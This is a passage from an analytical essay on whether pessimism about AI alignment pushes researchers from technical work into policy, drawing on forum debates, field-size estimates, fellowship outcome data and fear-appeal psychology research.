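This is a good argument against hiding an estimate, but also against exaggerating one. Bensinger acknowledged that the "0%" in Yudkowsky's post wasn't strictly literal. A reader who takes it literally will conclude that no career can help, because doubling zero gives zero. Even the idea of dignity makes sense only if the chance of survival is above zero. Someone choosing a career needs to know whether a pessimist means 0% or 2%, and which work the pessimist thinks would raise the chance of survival.

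*Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* says pessimists should be truthful without exaggerating their pessimism. It suggests that a pessimist first ask an optimist how likely catastrophe is if nobody acts. If the answer is above 5%, the two should stop arguing about how bad things are and discuss an approach that both find plausible.

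## The view that pessimism moves people from research into policy

A researcher who no longer expects the field to solve alignment in time can try to get it more time. Suppose she thinks the solution will take 40,000 person-months of research, and that 300 people have 60 months left before AGI arrives. Together they will do 18,000 person-months, less than half of what is needed. That total already includes her own 60, so staying in research won't close the gap. Delaying AGI by a little over six years would give the same 300 people enough time to finish. She might reasonably campaign for a treaty rather than write another paper, even if she thinks a treaty is unlikely.

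On this view, pessimists leave research for policy but keep trying to reduce the risk from AI. Their choice depends on believing both that alignment research will finish too late and that someone could get AI development delayed. If they think governments and companies will never slow down, pessimism about research gives them no reason to go into policy.

### The case for buying time

In November 2022, three people working on AI safety published a forum post arguing that more people should focus on buying time instead of doing technical research. A few months earlier, they had nearly always told technical people to work on the core problems of alignment. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working on delaying AGI and making AI companies more cautious, and they now wanted 40% to 60% to do so. They expected AGI in 5 to 15 years and thought current approaches to alignment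 were unlikely to work.

One of their arguments was that a year's delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year. They also argued that a typical fellow at MATS could write a paper demonstrating a known danger in a small AI system, but probably couldn't invent a new approach to alignment. They most wanted to move people into policy who had tried for years without finding a promising idea. They thought anyone with a promising approach to the core of the problem should continue their research.

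They also cared about when the delay came. If a test reveals that a model is dangerous just before its release, the company may stop and warn its competitors. In the post, they valued a year gained this way more than a year gained by slowing progress now. One commenter pointed out that the two can conflict, because a cautious company that slows down early may use up the lead it would need later.

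A follow-up by the same authors, *Ways to buy time*, makes the proposal look less like a move into policy. It lists seven kinds of work and labels three of them technical, two non-technical and two a mixture. The three projects that the authors thought could absorb the most people were all technical:

- demonstrating alignment failures in existing models
- making the arguments for AI risk more concrete
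- finding flaws in alignment proposals, especially those that AI companies were likely to use

A researcher who switched to one of these would still be doing technical research, so the switch wouldn't count as redirection. One commenter on the original post thought close to half of the field was already buying time under such a broad definition. If so, the field could have met the authors' target with hardly anyone changing jobs. The authors themselves were about to launch a competition with prizes of up to $100,000 for progress on two technical alignment problems.

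### How much delay is enough

A reader of the post turned its main argument into a formula. Someone who does an average amount of research contributes n months of it before AGI arrives. If she spends those months delaying AGI by m months instead, p other researchers each gain m months. Delay therefore wins if

m × p > n

With 60 months left and 300 researchers, she needs to cause a delay of more than 0.2 months, or about six days, which doesn't sound like much for five years' work.

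Another reader objected that about 30,000 people were making AI more capable, while 300 were working on alignment. Suppose an alignment researcher moves into policy and exactly offsets the work of one of those 30,000 people for 60 months. She delays AGI by 60/30,000 = 0.002 months, or about an hour and a half. The delay gives the 300 alignment researchers a total of 0.6 person-months, but she has given up 60 person-months of her own research. Staying in research would therefore contribute 100 times as much alignment work, and she would have to offset the work of 100 people to break even.

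Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in m, the length of the delay. The formula gives the delay she needs, while the objection uses an estimate of the delay she would get if she cancelled out one person's work. The original post estimated, in figures still being revised, that each hour a researcher spent on buying time would gain 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. If she spent 60 months on it and there were 300 researchers, the delay would be 0.3 to 1 month.

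| Assumption about one person's effect | Delay (m) | Research gained by 300 people | Research given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets one of 30,000 people | 0.002 months | 0.6 person-months | 60 person-months |
| Breaks even | 0.2 months | 60 person-months | 60 person-months |
| The post's low estimate | 0.3 months | 90 person-months | 60 person-months |
| The post's high estimate | 1 month | 300 person-months | 60 person-months |

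The largest estimate of m is 500 times the smallest, and nobody in the discussion had measured m. The model of offsetting people one at a time is probably too pessimistic about policy, because a law or a safety test can hold up thousands of people at once. However, the reader who proposed that model also made the good point that companies might be happy to adopt a cheap alignment method, whereas a request to stop building AGI threatens the plans of everyone who works on it, and a larger industry will resist harder.

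The delay she must cause to justify leaving also depends on how good she is at research. If she is ten times as productive as the average researcher, she needs to cause a two-month delay, but if she is a tenth as productive, about 15 hours is enough. One reader guessed that only about 30 of the 300 were really advancing alignment and that about 3,000 people were doing the same for AI capabilities. On those figures, the other 270 would lose little by leaving research, provided they could influence the 3,000, which the reader considered a very big "if".

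The formula works for one person, but it understates the delay each person must achieve when half of the field leaves, because the people who leave can't use the extra time for research. This example uses the midpoint of the post's proposal. If 240 of the 300 are doing research, they will complete 14,400 person-months in the 60 months left. If only 150 remain, they will need 96 months to do the same amount. The 90 people who switch therefore have to delay AGI by three years together, or 0.4 months each, which is twice the break-even figure for one person.

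But growth in the field shortens the delay one person needs to achieve to break even, because the added time comes at the end, when there are more researchers to use it. If a field of 300 researchers grows by 21% a year, it will have about 780 after five years, and one person would break even with a delay of a little over two days.

All of this assumes that more research means more safety, which the most pessimistic people doubt. A comment on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes a sizeable group who think none of the current research is promising. They value a short delay mainly because it might make a long one possible. The commenter adds that even this plan ultimately depends on technical research, though future researchers might have to do it. If a campaign won a thirty-year pause but left nobody studying alignment, most of the pause would be wasted.

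### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the world would get a lot worse if more people followed the post's advice. He called his reply a quick rant, and he wasn't against the work itself. He thought buying time was among the best things he personally could do. His main objections were these:

- Telling people how powerful AGI will be makes many of them want to build it, so they can influence how people use it.
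- People seeking political power are tempted to exaggerate or lie, which drives away honest colleagues and muddles everyone's thinking.
- Vague concern about safety turns into a fight over who controls AI, and into rules that do little good. He compared this to nuclear power, which he thought heavy regulation had failed to make safer.
- Safety-minded people had already joined AI companies to gain influence, and in his view they had mostly helped the companies build AGI faster.

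The first and last of these mean that m could be negative. Suppose an advocate has a 1% chance of causing a two-year delay, which is worth 0.24 months on average, more than she would achieve in research. If she also has a 10% chance of inspiring a rival project that brings AGI forward by a month, her average falls to 0.14 months and research becomes the better choice, though small changes to either guess would reverse this.

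Habryka was especially worried about who would switch. He could imagine some fairly talented people doing more to buy time, but the thought of a community of 10,000 all trying it terrified him. He didn't want young people to spend their first few years in the field persuading others, because he thought it would stop them from engaging honestly with the ideas. Another commenter suspected that anyone who would leave technical research because of a single post was probably a poor fit for ambitious attempts to buy time.

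*Ways to buy time* agreed with many of Habryka's concerns and asked readers to contact its authors before doing anything risky. But it favored moving people out of alignment research if they had evidence that they were weak at it, whereas Habryka expected people without a detailed understanding of the problem to do most of the damage. Someone who struggles to invent theories might still be an excellent negotiator, but failing at theory is not evidence of skill at negotiation.

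The post said little about governments, and its authors admitted that they had less experience there. One commenter thought this was a mistake. They argued that people who dismissed governments as hopeless had mostly learned about them from the news, and that the United States government was plainly powerful enough to deserve serious thought. The commenter later added in a note that they had become less optimistic about the idea.

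### MIRI's change of mission

In 2023, MIRI, which had worked on alignment since about 2003, made public communication and policy its top priority, although it continued to support some technical research. It announced the change in a strategy update at the start of 2024. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the organization changed direction because it had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

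The dates suggest that the first reason wasn't enough. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They didn't turn to policy then. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, supporting smaller research projects and explaining its pessimism to others in the field. Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post dates from this period. According to the strategy update, MIRI had much more hope in a technical solution than in a treaty until shortly before the change.

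After ChatGPT came out, policymakers and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME* in March 2023 calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the United States Senate, opened a forum there by asking the guests for their p(doom).

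MIRI wrote in the update that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of looked even less likely to work. If governments wouldn't agree to a ban, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

One MIRI staff member disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. This person wanted MIRI to do technical work that would help regulators, such as research on safety standards. They also expected more in the next one to three years from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation.

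One reader who supported MIRI's move into policy asked whether its staff could make the change, since MIRI might have recruited them largely for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment. A more critical commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. Another feared that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would stop people from trying new ideas. That commenter thought only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, too few to show that the problem was too hard to solve.

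A member of MIRI's communications team later partly answered the question about staff. MIRI had set up a communications team and a Technical Governance Team, and was doing much less alignment research than before (MIRI, 2024). In its end-of-year update, MIRI also mentioned several new teams created for the new strategy (MIRI, 2024). A Technical Governance Team can use some of researchers' existing skills. But a new team can also consist of new recruits, so MIRI's change of mission doesn't by itself show that its researchers changed careers.

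Yudkowsky and Soares moved from leading research to public advocacy, for different reasons. Yudkowsky has said he no longer believes that present-day civilisation would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, partly because its institutions can't tell real progress from fake. Soares thinks the technical problem is roughly as hard as mastering other sciences, rather than extraordinarily difficult. But he also thinks that almost nobody is working on the hard parts, and that people will probably build a fatal system before they have learned enough.

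Both men think humanity should first find ways to make people more intelligent, then leave alignment to those smarter people. The formula above fits their case badly because their main reason for wanting a delay isn't to give today's researchers a few thousand more person-months for the same work.

They can also get an unusual amount of attention. Someone whose article attracts millions of readers has some reason to expect a large m. A second-year PhD student with the same p(doom) has much less reason to, and might agree with everything Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* and still sensibly stay in research.

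### Whether the field has shifted

If many pessimists had moved into policy, we might expect governance work to have grown faster than technical research, and it appears to have done so. In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on everything else in the field, mostly policy, governance and advocacy. His *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the 2025 figures at about 600 and 500. The technical share fell from 75% to 55%, but the number of technical staff doubled.

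We can't tell from these totals how many people moved, since newcomers may have replaced researchers who left for policy. Even the fall in the technical share may partly reflect who was counted. McAleese lists the organisations with their founding dates, which allows a rough check. If policy became much more attractive after 2022, the organisations founded since then should focus more on policy than the older ones.

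| Group | Technical staff | Non-technical staff | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's estimate for 2022 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| McAleese's estimate for 2025 | 600 | 500 | 55% |
| 2025 staff of organisations founded by 2022 | 361 | 294 | 55% |
| 2025 staff of organisations founded since 2023 | 243 | 195 | 55% |

Old and new organisations have almost exactly the same balance of technical and non-technical staff. The older ones also have 294 non-technical staff, nearly three times the 2022 estimate for the whole field. Either they grew very quickly or the 2022 estimate missed a lot of people. McAleese included more organisations in his second count, and he thought this was one reason its figures for past years were higher. Some of the shift may still be real, since older governance groups could have grown faster than older technical ones, but the staffing figures aren't enough to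 tell.

MIRI's entries show how coarse the lists are. One describes it as a technical organisation with ten staff that closed in 2024, and another as an advocacy organisation with five staff that began in 2024, but MIRI was still doing some alignment research that year. The five advocacy staff may not include any of the ten technical staff.

Other errors probably make governance look too large. In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on governance of the most advanced AI. A technical safety researcher at a university said the list missed many academics like them.

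Training programmes still mostly produce technical researchers. An April 2026 review of AI safety hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year, with a guess in the mid-hundreds for governance fellowships. Some people may attend more than one fellowship, and many won't stay in the field, but the gap is large enough to suggest that pessimism hasn't led most newcomers to skip research and go straight into policy.

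### Other reasons to work on policy

Much of the growth in governance has little to do with despair about alignment. Three government bodies founded since 2023 (the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation) account for 85 of the 195 non-technical staff at new organisations in McAleese's lists. PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI, which campaign to stop or slow the most advanced AI, account for 35. A lawyer who joins the European AI Office to enforce European law may have no opinion on whether alignment is solvable.

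Governments also created technical jobs. McAleese counts 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, twice as many as its non-technical staff. A researcher who moved there from a university would have joined a government but continued to do research.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month as the post on buying time, which makes the causes especially hard to separate. ChatGPT shortened many people's timelines, which gave pessimists a reason to doubt that research would finish in time. It also made politicians interested in AI, which gave both optimists and pessimists a reason to think policy work could succeed. The number of researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, according to McAleese. Many of them may have come from law or political science, or added the label to work they were already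 doing. More money for governance groups would also have produced growth, whatever their new staff believed.

A study of pessimism's effect would need to follow technical researchers who had equal hope in policy but different views about alignment, and check whether the pessimists left more often. The MIRI case suggests that pessimism about alignment and hope in policy both matter, since MIRI's leaders lost hope in their research about three years before they made policy their priority. But MIRI is one organisation with unusually pessimistic leaders.

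People who want AI to slow down can stay in technical work, as supporters of the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" could. In a forum discussion about whether safety researchers at AI companies should say publicly that a global halt would be better, one person doubted that even 50 out of thousands of employees would do it. Another agreed that 50 would be hard to get, but thought 12 respected people at a single company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Those 12 would probably have less effect on their colleagues if they resigned first.

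## The view that jobs, mentors and money matter more than beliefs

Someone who wants to do technical research still needs a job or a grant, and usually a supervisor, whatever she thinks the odds of solving alignment are. The fourth view is that these practical needs mostly explain who joins the field and who leaves. People who hold this view can agree that beliefs affect how many people want to do the research, but they think far more people want to do it than can.

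A simple model shows why that would matter:

number who join = the smaller of (willing and qualified people, available places)

If 30 qualified people want one research post and pessimism puts off half of them, the organisation still hires one person. Similarly, if alarm draws more applicants to MATS, the programme still has only about 120 places. Beliefs may change who gets a place, but they change the number of researchers only if there are more places than willing people.

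Technical research seems to have more candidates than places. Kairos, which runs training programmes, reports in an April 2026 post, *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract five or fewer. Kairos relied on its own experience and on anecdotes from organisations it knows. It was also announcing a programme for non-researchers, which gave it a reason to stress the contrast. But Kidd has also written that many people MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers who "can't find better options".

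### What newcomers want and worry about

When MATS asked 16 fellows in 2024 about their main career uncertainties, at least 60% worried about their technical readiness, and a similar share about the small number of jobs. Between 30% and 50% mentioned funding and stability, and fellows from outside the United States consistently brought up visas and location. The worry that "alignment is unsolvable" was in a group of concerns that no more than 30% raised, which means four people at most. This fits the view that practical problems matter more than doubts about alignment. However, people who are asked about their careers will probably talk about jobs and skills, and may not mention doubts that alignment is solvable unless they are asked how likely the research is to succeed. These fellows had also chosen to spend four extra months on research, so few of them were likely to think it was hopeless.

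Many people also want to do the work before anyone trains them. In a follow-up of 342 people who took an introductory AI safety course in 2022, 105 had moved into roughly full-time work in the field, and 85 of those had already wanted to when they applied to the course. The course seems to have helped them mainly by getting them into suitable roles sooner. The follow-up doesn't show how many of the others wanted to join but couldn't.

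### What follows a fellowship

For newcomers who get into a fellowship, the shortage of jobs becomes pressing when the fellowship ends. The hiring review in the previous section took its projection of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 from Kairos and treated them all as technical. Kairos used some private information and extrapolated from counts that stop in late 2024. Its projection covers 20 programmes, including two that train policy researchers, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, so the number of technical fellows must be lower.

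Even if only half of these fellows are technical, that is at least 1,000 people in a year, compared with the about 600 technical staff McAleese counted in 2025. Many fellowships are short or part-time, some people do more than one, and McAleese's count missed many academics. Still, the existing organisations could hardly hire most of the people who finish.

Fellows who wanted to continue after MATS's winter programme in early 2024 could apply for a four-month extension, but they had to raise their own money, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Of the 50 who applied, 36 got in, and nobody dropped out. Of the 18 who answered a follow-up about five months after the extension, six were doing independent research, four were on PhD programmes, and three were unemployed. MATS puts the share working at established organisations at 6% in one place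 and about 17% in another, which would mean one person or three. Most of the group had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so succeeding.

A 2026 forum discussion cited this group's 17% unemployment rate as a sign of how insecure the field is. That figure represents three people, and half of the group didn't answer. The rate would be 8% if everyone who didn't answer had found work, but higher than 17% if people without jobs were less likely to answer. MATS blamed the unemployment partly on a shortage of jobs, but also on gaps in technical skill and on fellows having no backup plan.

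Fellows' prospects have improved in some ways since then. MATS (2026) advertises that over 80% of its fellows now receive a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, at $7,680 a month. Together with the ten-week fellowship, that provides roughly 8 to 14 months of income. Pivotal (2026) offers up to six months of extra funding, but only for strong projects. But the Long-Term Future Fund, which many independent researchers relied on, is closing, and a new Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff will replace it.

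An analysis of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so at least 13 had done both. The share who did another fellowship afterwards was zero at the two smallest programmes, 6.9% at MATS and 20.2% at ERA, another research fellowship. These shares will probably rise, because some people in the data were still in their first fellowship.

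The analyst thought so many repeat fellowships looked inefficient. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a fellowship is a way to pay for a career change, which takes some people three months and others six. A second fellowship can therefore mean that someone failed to find a job or needed more training, and the data don't distinguish between the two.

### Why there are so few posts

More money wouldn't automatically create enough jobs for all these fellows. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 people who hire, lead research or fund work in AI safety. Organisations said they lacked senior researchers to supervise newcomers, even where they had the money to hire. They therefore looked for people who could work almost alone from the start, which makes it hard for newcomers to get the supervision they need to become independent. Organisations found suitable candidates mostly by having worked with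 them before or through recommendations from trusted colleagues.

Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise three newcomers. It can take on 300, whether 1,000 or 10,000 people want to join. Doubling the budget would raise salaries or pay for more computing, but it wouldn't add many places until some of the 300 became supervisors.

Leading AI companies have more money, but they fill many of their safety engineering jobs from their existing staff, according to the same interviews. Those jobs involve adding safety measures to products without making the products worse at other tasks, a skill that is hard to learn elsewhere. Several organisations expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI systems took over more of it. If they are right, a newcomer in 2027 could find it harder to get a job than one in 2024, even if the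 field keeps growing.

Grants are slow to reach researchers because too few people are available to assess them. One estimate is that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and some of them say they leave promising projects unfunded because they have no time to assess them. This helps explain why some researchers don't know what they will live on in six months, even though the field has plenty of money. Kairos has raised $50 million in 2026 for its programmes, which could produce many more trained people, although part of its aim is to train the managers and organisers who would help organisations grow.

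Some fellows get around the shortage of jobs by founding organisations. MATS says that 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. One of these founders told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wouldn't exist without the programme. A fellowship that produces a founder can create jobs for other fellows, so it is more valuable than its number of places suggests.

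### What 80% retention includes

In a call for applications, MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 are working in AI safety or security. This is the best-known figure for how many people stay in the field, and it seems to be evidence against large losses of any kind. But MATS gave the same percentage in an earlier call, so the newer figure may be repeated from there. Neither call defines what counts as work in AI safety or security. The earlier one lists RAND, a policy research institute, among the places where alumni have gone, so the 80% could include people who left technical research for policy.

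The figure also includes people without permanent jobs. A forum commenter quoted results from MATS's 2024 alumni survey in which 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which is more than a third of those still in the field. Only 1.4% were working on making AI more capable.

MATS (2026) analysed a later survey of alumni and warns that its 123 respondents were heavily skewed towards the engaged and successful. One table shows 94% of a cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap almost completely or the responses were miscoded. The survey is more useful on what alumni thought they had gained from the programme. They most often mentioned better skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference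 from a mentor (21). These answers fit the view that people need a way into the field more than they need persuading, though alumni would tend to give such answers when asked about the benefits of a training programme.

A participant in the forum discussion inferred that people who stay in AI safety are mostly moving between temporary positions. Repeated fellowships can't account for much of the 80%, since only 6.9% of MATS alumni in the analysis of nine fellowships had gone on to another fellowship. Grants and extensions could account for more, but checking this would require data on what kind of contracts alumni have and when they end, which no published census of the field collects.

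### The comparison with early-career academia

Working conditions may also explain some of the distress that others attribute to fear of catastrophe. In the 2026 discussion of Greenberg's survey, one person compared its results with figures for PhD students and postdocs and found them fairly similar. This person suspected that people in AI safety prefer the flattering explanation that they suffer because their work is so important. A more ordinary explanation would be that they work long hours, compete for status and don't know where their careers are going.

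The commenter had used a chatbot to find the academic figures. They trace them to two surveys by the journal *Nature*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) and some smaller studies. Set side by side, the questions turn out to differ in almost every case:

| Problem in Greenberg's survey | Share | Academic figure | Who the academics were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns | 6,320 PhD students (*Nature*, 2019) |
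| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts | 302 PhD students in Australia |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 39.3% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder; 17% had clinically significant symptoms | 7,600 postdocs (*Nature*); 15,626 PhD students (meta-analysis) |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 26.5% had symptoms of a depressive disorder; 24% had clinically significant symptoms | The same two sources |
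| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely | 222 doctoral researchers in the Berlin area, during Covid |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns | 7,600 postdocs (*Nature*) |

Most people who worry don't have an anxiety disorder, so 54% and 17% could come from equally anxious groups. The two academic figures for anxiety also differ from each other by more than the higher one differs from Greenberg's. The figures of 39.3% and 26.5% need particular caution, because the comment attributes them to *Nature*'s survey of postdocs, and a journal's survey of its readers' careers would not usually screen for disorders.

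The questions about leaving differ in the opposite direction. The academic figure counts only people who considered leaving for mental health reasons, yet it is still higher than Greenberg's figure, which includes cutting back. Asking both groups the same question might well make academia look worse. The table therefore gives no good reason to think that people in AI safety are more or less distressed than young academics.

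Another participant argued that even equal distress would be evidence of a special burden. Academia has low pay, too many PhDs and little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy without those problems, something else must be making them so. The argument depends on a simple sum:

distress = effect of working conditions + effect of facing catastrophe

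If people in AI safety and academia are equally distressed overall, and academics feel no distress from facing catastrophe, then facing catastrophe adds as much distress in AI safety as better conditions there remove. If conditions there are no better, it adds none.

A third participant disputed the premise about conditions. They pointed to the fellowships, short grants and scarce permanent posts described above, and argued that someone on a three-month programme has even less security than a postdoc whose contract lasts a year or more. They conceded that some fellowships pay well, and did not claim that fear of catastrophe contributes little. This is a good reply for newcomers, but it applies much less to people with permanent, well-paid jobs at AI companies, and nobody in the discussion knew how many of Greenberg's respondents had such jobs.

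Differences between the people who choose each field also affect a comparison of two whole fields. Comparisons within AI safety would be more informative, both between people with the same p(doom) but different job security and between people with equally secure jobs but a different p(doom).

### What beliefs could still explain

People who think beliefs matter more can accept nearly all of this evidence. They would say that poor conditions determine who can stay, while beliefs determine whether people try to join and how much insecurity they will put up with.

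Ordinary career incentives can't easily explain why some people leave secure jobs for a long, demanding search for work in AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field, not all of them as researchers. Their motives included concern about catastrophe and a sense of responsibility. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and most of the interviewees reported spending hundreds of hours on activities such as applications and courses. One went through an eight-stage hiring process that lasted eight months. Most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article about hiring problems, so they may have had worse experiences than is typical.

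Patience matters most when jobs are scarce. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of finding a post each month. Her chance of getting one is 27% (1 − 0.9³) if she gives up after three months and 72% (1 − 0.9¹²) if she keeps looking for a year. With a monthly chance of 50%, she would have an 88% chance within three months, and looking for a year would add only 12 points. Researcher C, who thinks research could lower the risk by 20 points, has a better reason than researcher B to keep looking. But people with savings or a well-paid partner can afford to look for longer, whatever they believe.

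If the number of posts is fixed, C, by persisting, only takes a post that someone else would have had. But pessimism among supervisors can reduce the number of posts. If ten of the 100 senior researchers in the example left for policy work, newcomers would lose 30 places. A survey of those newcomers would show that they lacked mentors, but not that pessimism had led the mentors to leave.

Funding also depends on beliefs. Philanthropists fund technical research because they think the risk is serious and the research could reduce it, and Coefficient Giving probably supplies more than half of what they give to AI safety. If its staff came to think that alignment research couldn't succeed in time, they might move their grants to policy. Technical researchers would then lose their jobs without having changed their own minds, and if asked, most would truthfully say they left because the funding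 ran out.

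## What psychology finds about fear and the belief that action helps

The four views first disagree about how a frightening message affects the people who hear it. If alarm brings in researchers, a grave warning should make more people act, but if hopelessness drives researchers out, it should discourage people unless it comes with a remedy they believe in. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. They have tested hundreds of these messages, mostly about health, and still disagree about how well they work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, another American organisation, considers them ineffective.

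### How people respond to a threat

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential theory of fear appeals, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). She wanted to explain why some of them fail. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes how people respond:

1. They judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing.
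2. If the threat seems serious, they judge the remedy. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would reduce the threat. Self-efficacy is the belief that one is able to carry it out.
3. If they think they can reduce the threat, they deal with the danger.
4. If they think they can't, they deal with their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or dismiss the message as manipulation.

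Perceived threat therefore determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to reduce the danger or their fear. Both kinds of efficacy matter in the model. One person may trust sunscreen to prevent skin cancer but know she'll never remember to use it. Another may find it easy to use but think years of sunburn have already done the damage. Witte would expect either of them to stop thinking about skin cancer if it frightened them enough.

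Combining high and low threat with high and low efficacy gives four cases. The last column applies them to someone who could do alignment research.

| Threat | Efficacy | Skin cancer | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Wears sunscreen | Applies for a research fellowship |
| High | Low | Thinks it is too late and avoids the subject | Thinks nothing will help and stops reading about AI |
| Low | High | Trusts sunscreen but doesn't bother with it | Could do the research but sees no need for it |
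| Low | Low | Gives it no thought | Gives it no thought |

Witte's example of low threat with high efficacy is radon, a natural radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. In 1988, American health and environmental officials said 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they thought radon wasn't very dangerous or that their own homes had less of it than average. People who think alarm brings in researchers worry that the public will respond to AI in a similar way.

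Witte also thought that people weigh efficacy against threat, and that fear stops motivating them to act at a critical point, when the threat starts to seem greater than their efficacy. Suppose someone rates both out of 10, and her efficacy stays at 6. A warning that raises the threat from 2 to 5 will make her do more about the danger. If another warning raises it to 8, she will stop trying to reduce the danger and start managing her fear, whereas with an efficacy of 9 she would have kept trying.

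This could describe a researcher who works harder as her p(doom) rises and then suddenly loses heart. The critical point depends on what she thinks she can do, rather than being a fixed threshold such as 95%. But threat and efficacy have no common unit, so it's hard to say in advance where anyone's critical point lies. Explaining every failure afterwards by saying that the threat must have exceeded the efficacy doesn't test the model.

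### Whether fear backfires without a remedy

In *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, the training and research organisation ORAU gives a common version of the theory, that fear appeals can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. This could mean that people who hear such a message do less than they would have done without it, or that the message still helps, but less than one that offers a remedy. Only the first, stronger claim implies that alarming people without giving them hope would leave alignment research with fewer recruits than not alarming them.

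Meta-analyses usually report the effect of a message as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 means the average person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. A negative d would mean the message backfired.

In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen concluded that strong fear appeals persuade people better than weak ones. Strong fear with high efficacy changed behaviour the most. With low efficacy, strong fear produced the most defensive responses, such as avoidance, as they expected from the model. These defensive responses are evidence that people manage their fear, but they don't establish the strong claim, because people can react defensively and still do more than they would have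 without the message.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2013 from far fewer experiments. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) report their main figures in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*. Across eight comparisons, fear appeals had an average effect on behaviour of 0.11, not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a separate analysis of six comparisons, strong fear appeals worked better when self-efficacy and response efficacy were both high than when either was low (d = 0.31).

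*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) describes the 2013 result inconsistently. The introduction lists it as a finding of negative effects, which would support the strong claim, but the article later cites it as agreeing with its own conclusion that efficacy statements make fear appeals more effective. The overall effect of 0.11 wasn't negative, so any backfiring must have been limited to messages with low efficacy. The six comparisons suggest that efficacy matters, but they are weak evidence that fear without it does harm.

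Tannenbaum and colleagues tested both claims on much more data, 248 samples with 27,372 people. They combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score for each sample. The average effect of fear appeals was 0.29, with 0.43 for messages that included an efficacy statement and 0.21 for those that didn't. They therefore accepted the weak claim, that fear appeals work better with an efficacy statement, and rejected the strong claim, that fear appeals backfire without one. They also found no other circumstance in which fear appeals backfired.

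However, a message that leaves out the remedy doesn't necessarily leave people without hope. Witte expects people who hear nothing about efficacy to rely on what they already believe, and most smokers already know that quitting would help. Someone who hears for the first time that AI could kill everyone has no such knowledge. The experiments most relevant to alignment pessimism are those in which the message casts doubt on the remedy.

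Bigsby and Albarracín separated messages that cast doubt on a remedy from those that merely didn't mention one. They analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, and looked only at intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals that supported the remedy had an average effect of 0.35. Those that cast doubt on it still had an average effect of 0.23, based on 17 comparisons with 1,311 people, so here too the fear appeals didn't backfire on average.

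| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Main effect | When efficacy was low or the message gave no remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Up to 24 comparisons for each result on efficacy | Strong fear appeals persuaded better than weak ones | Most defensive responses; doesn't establish backfire |
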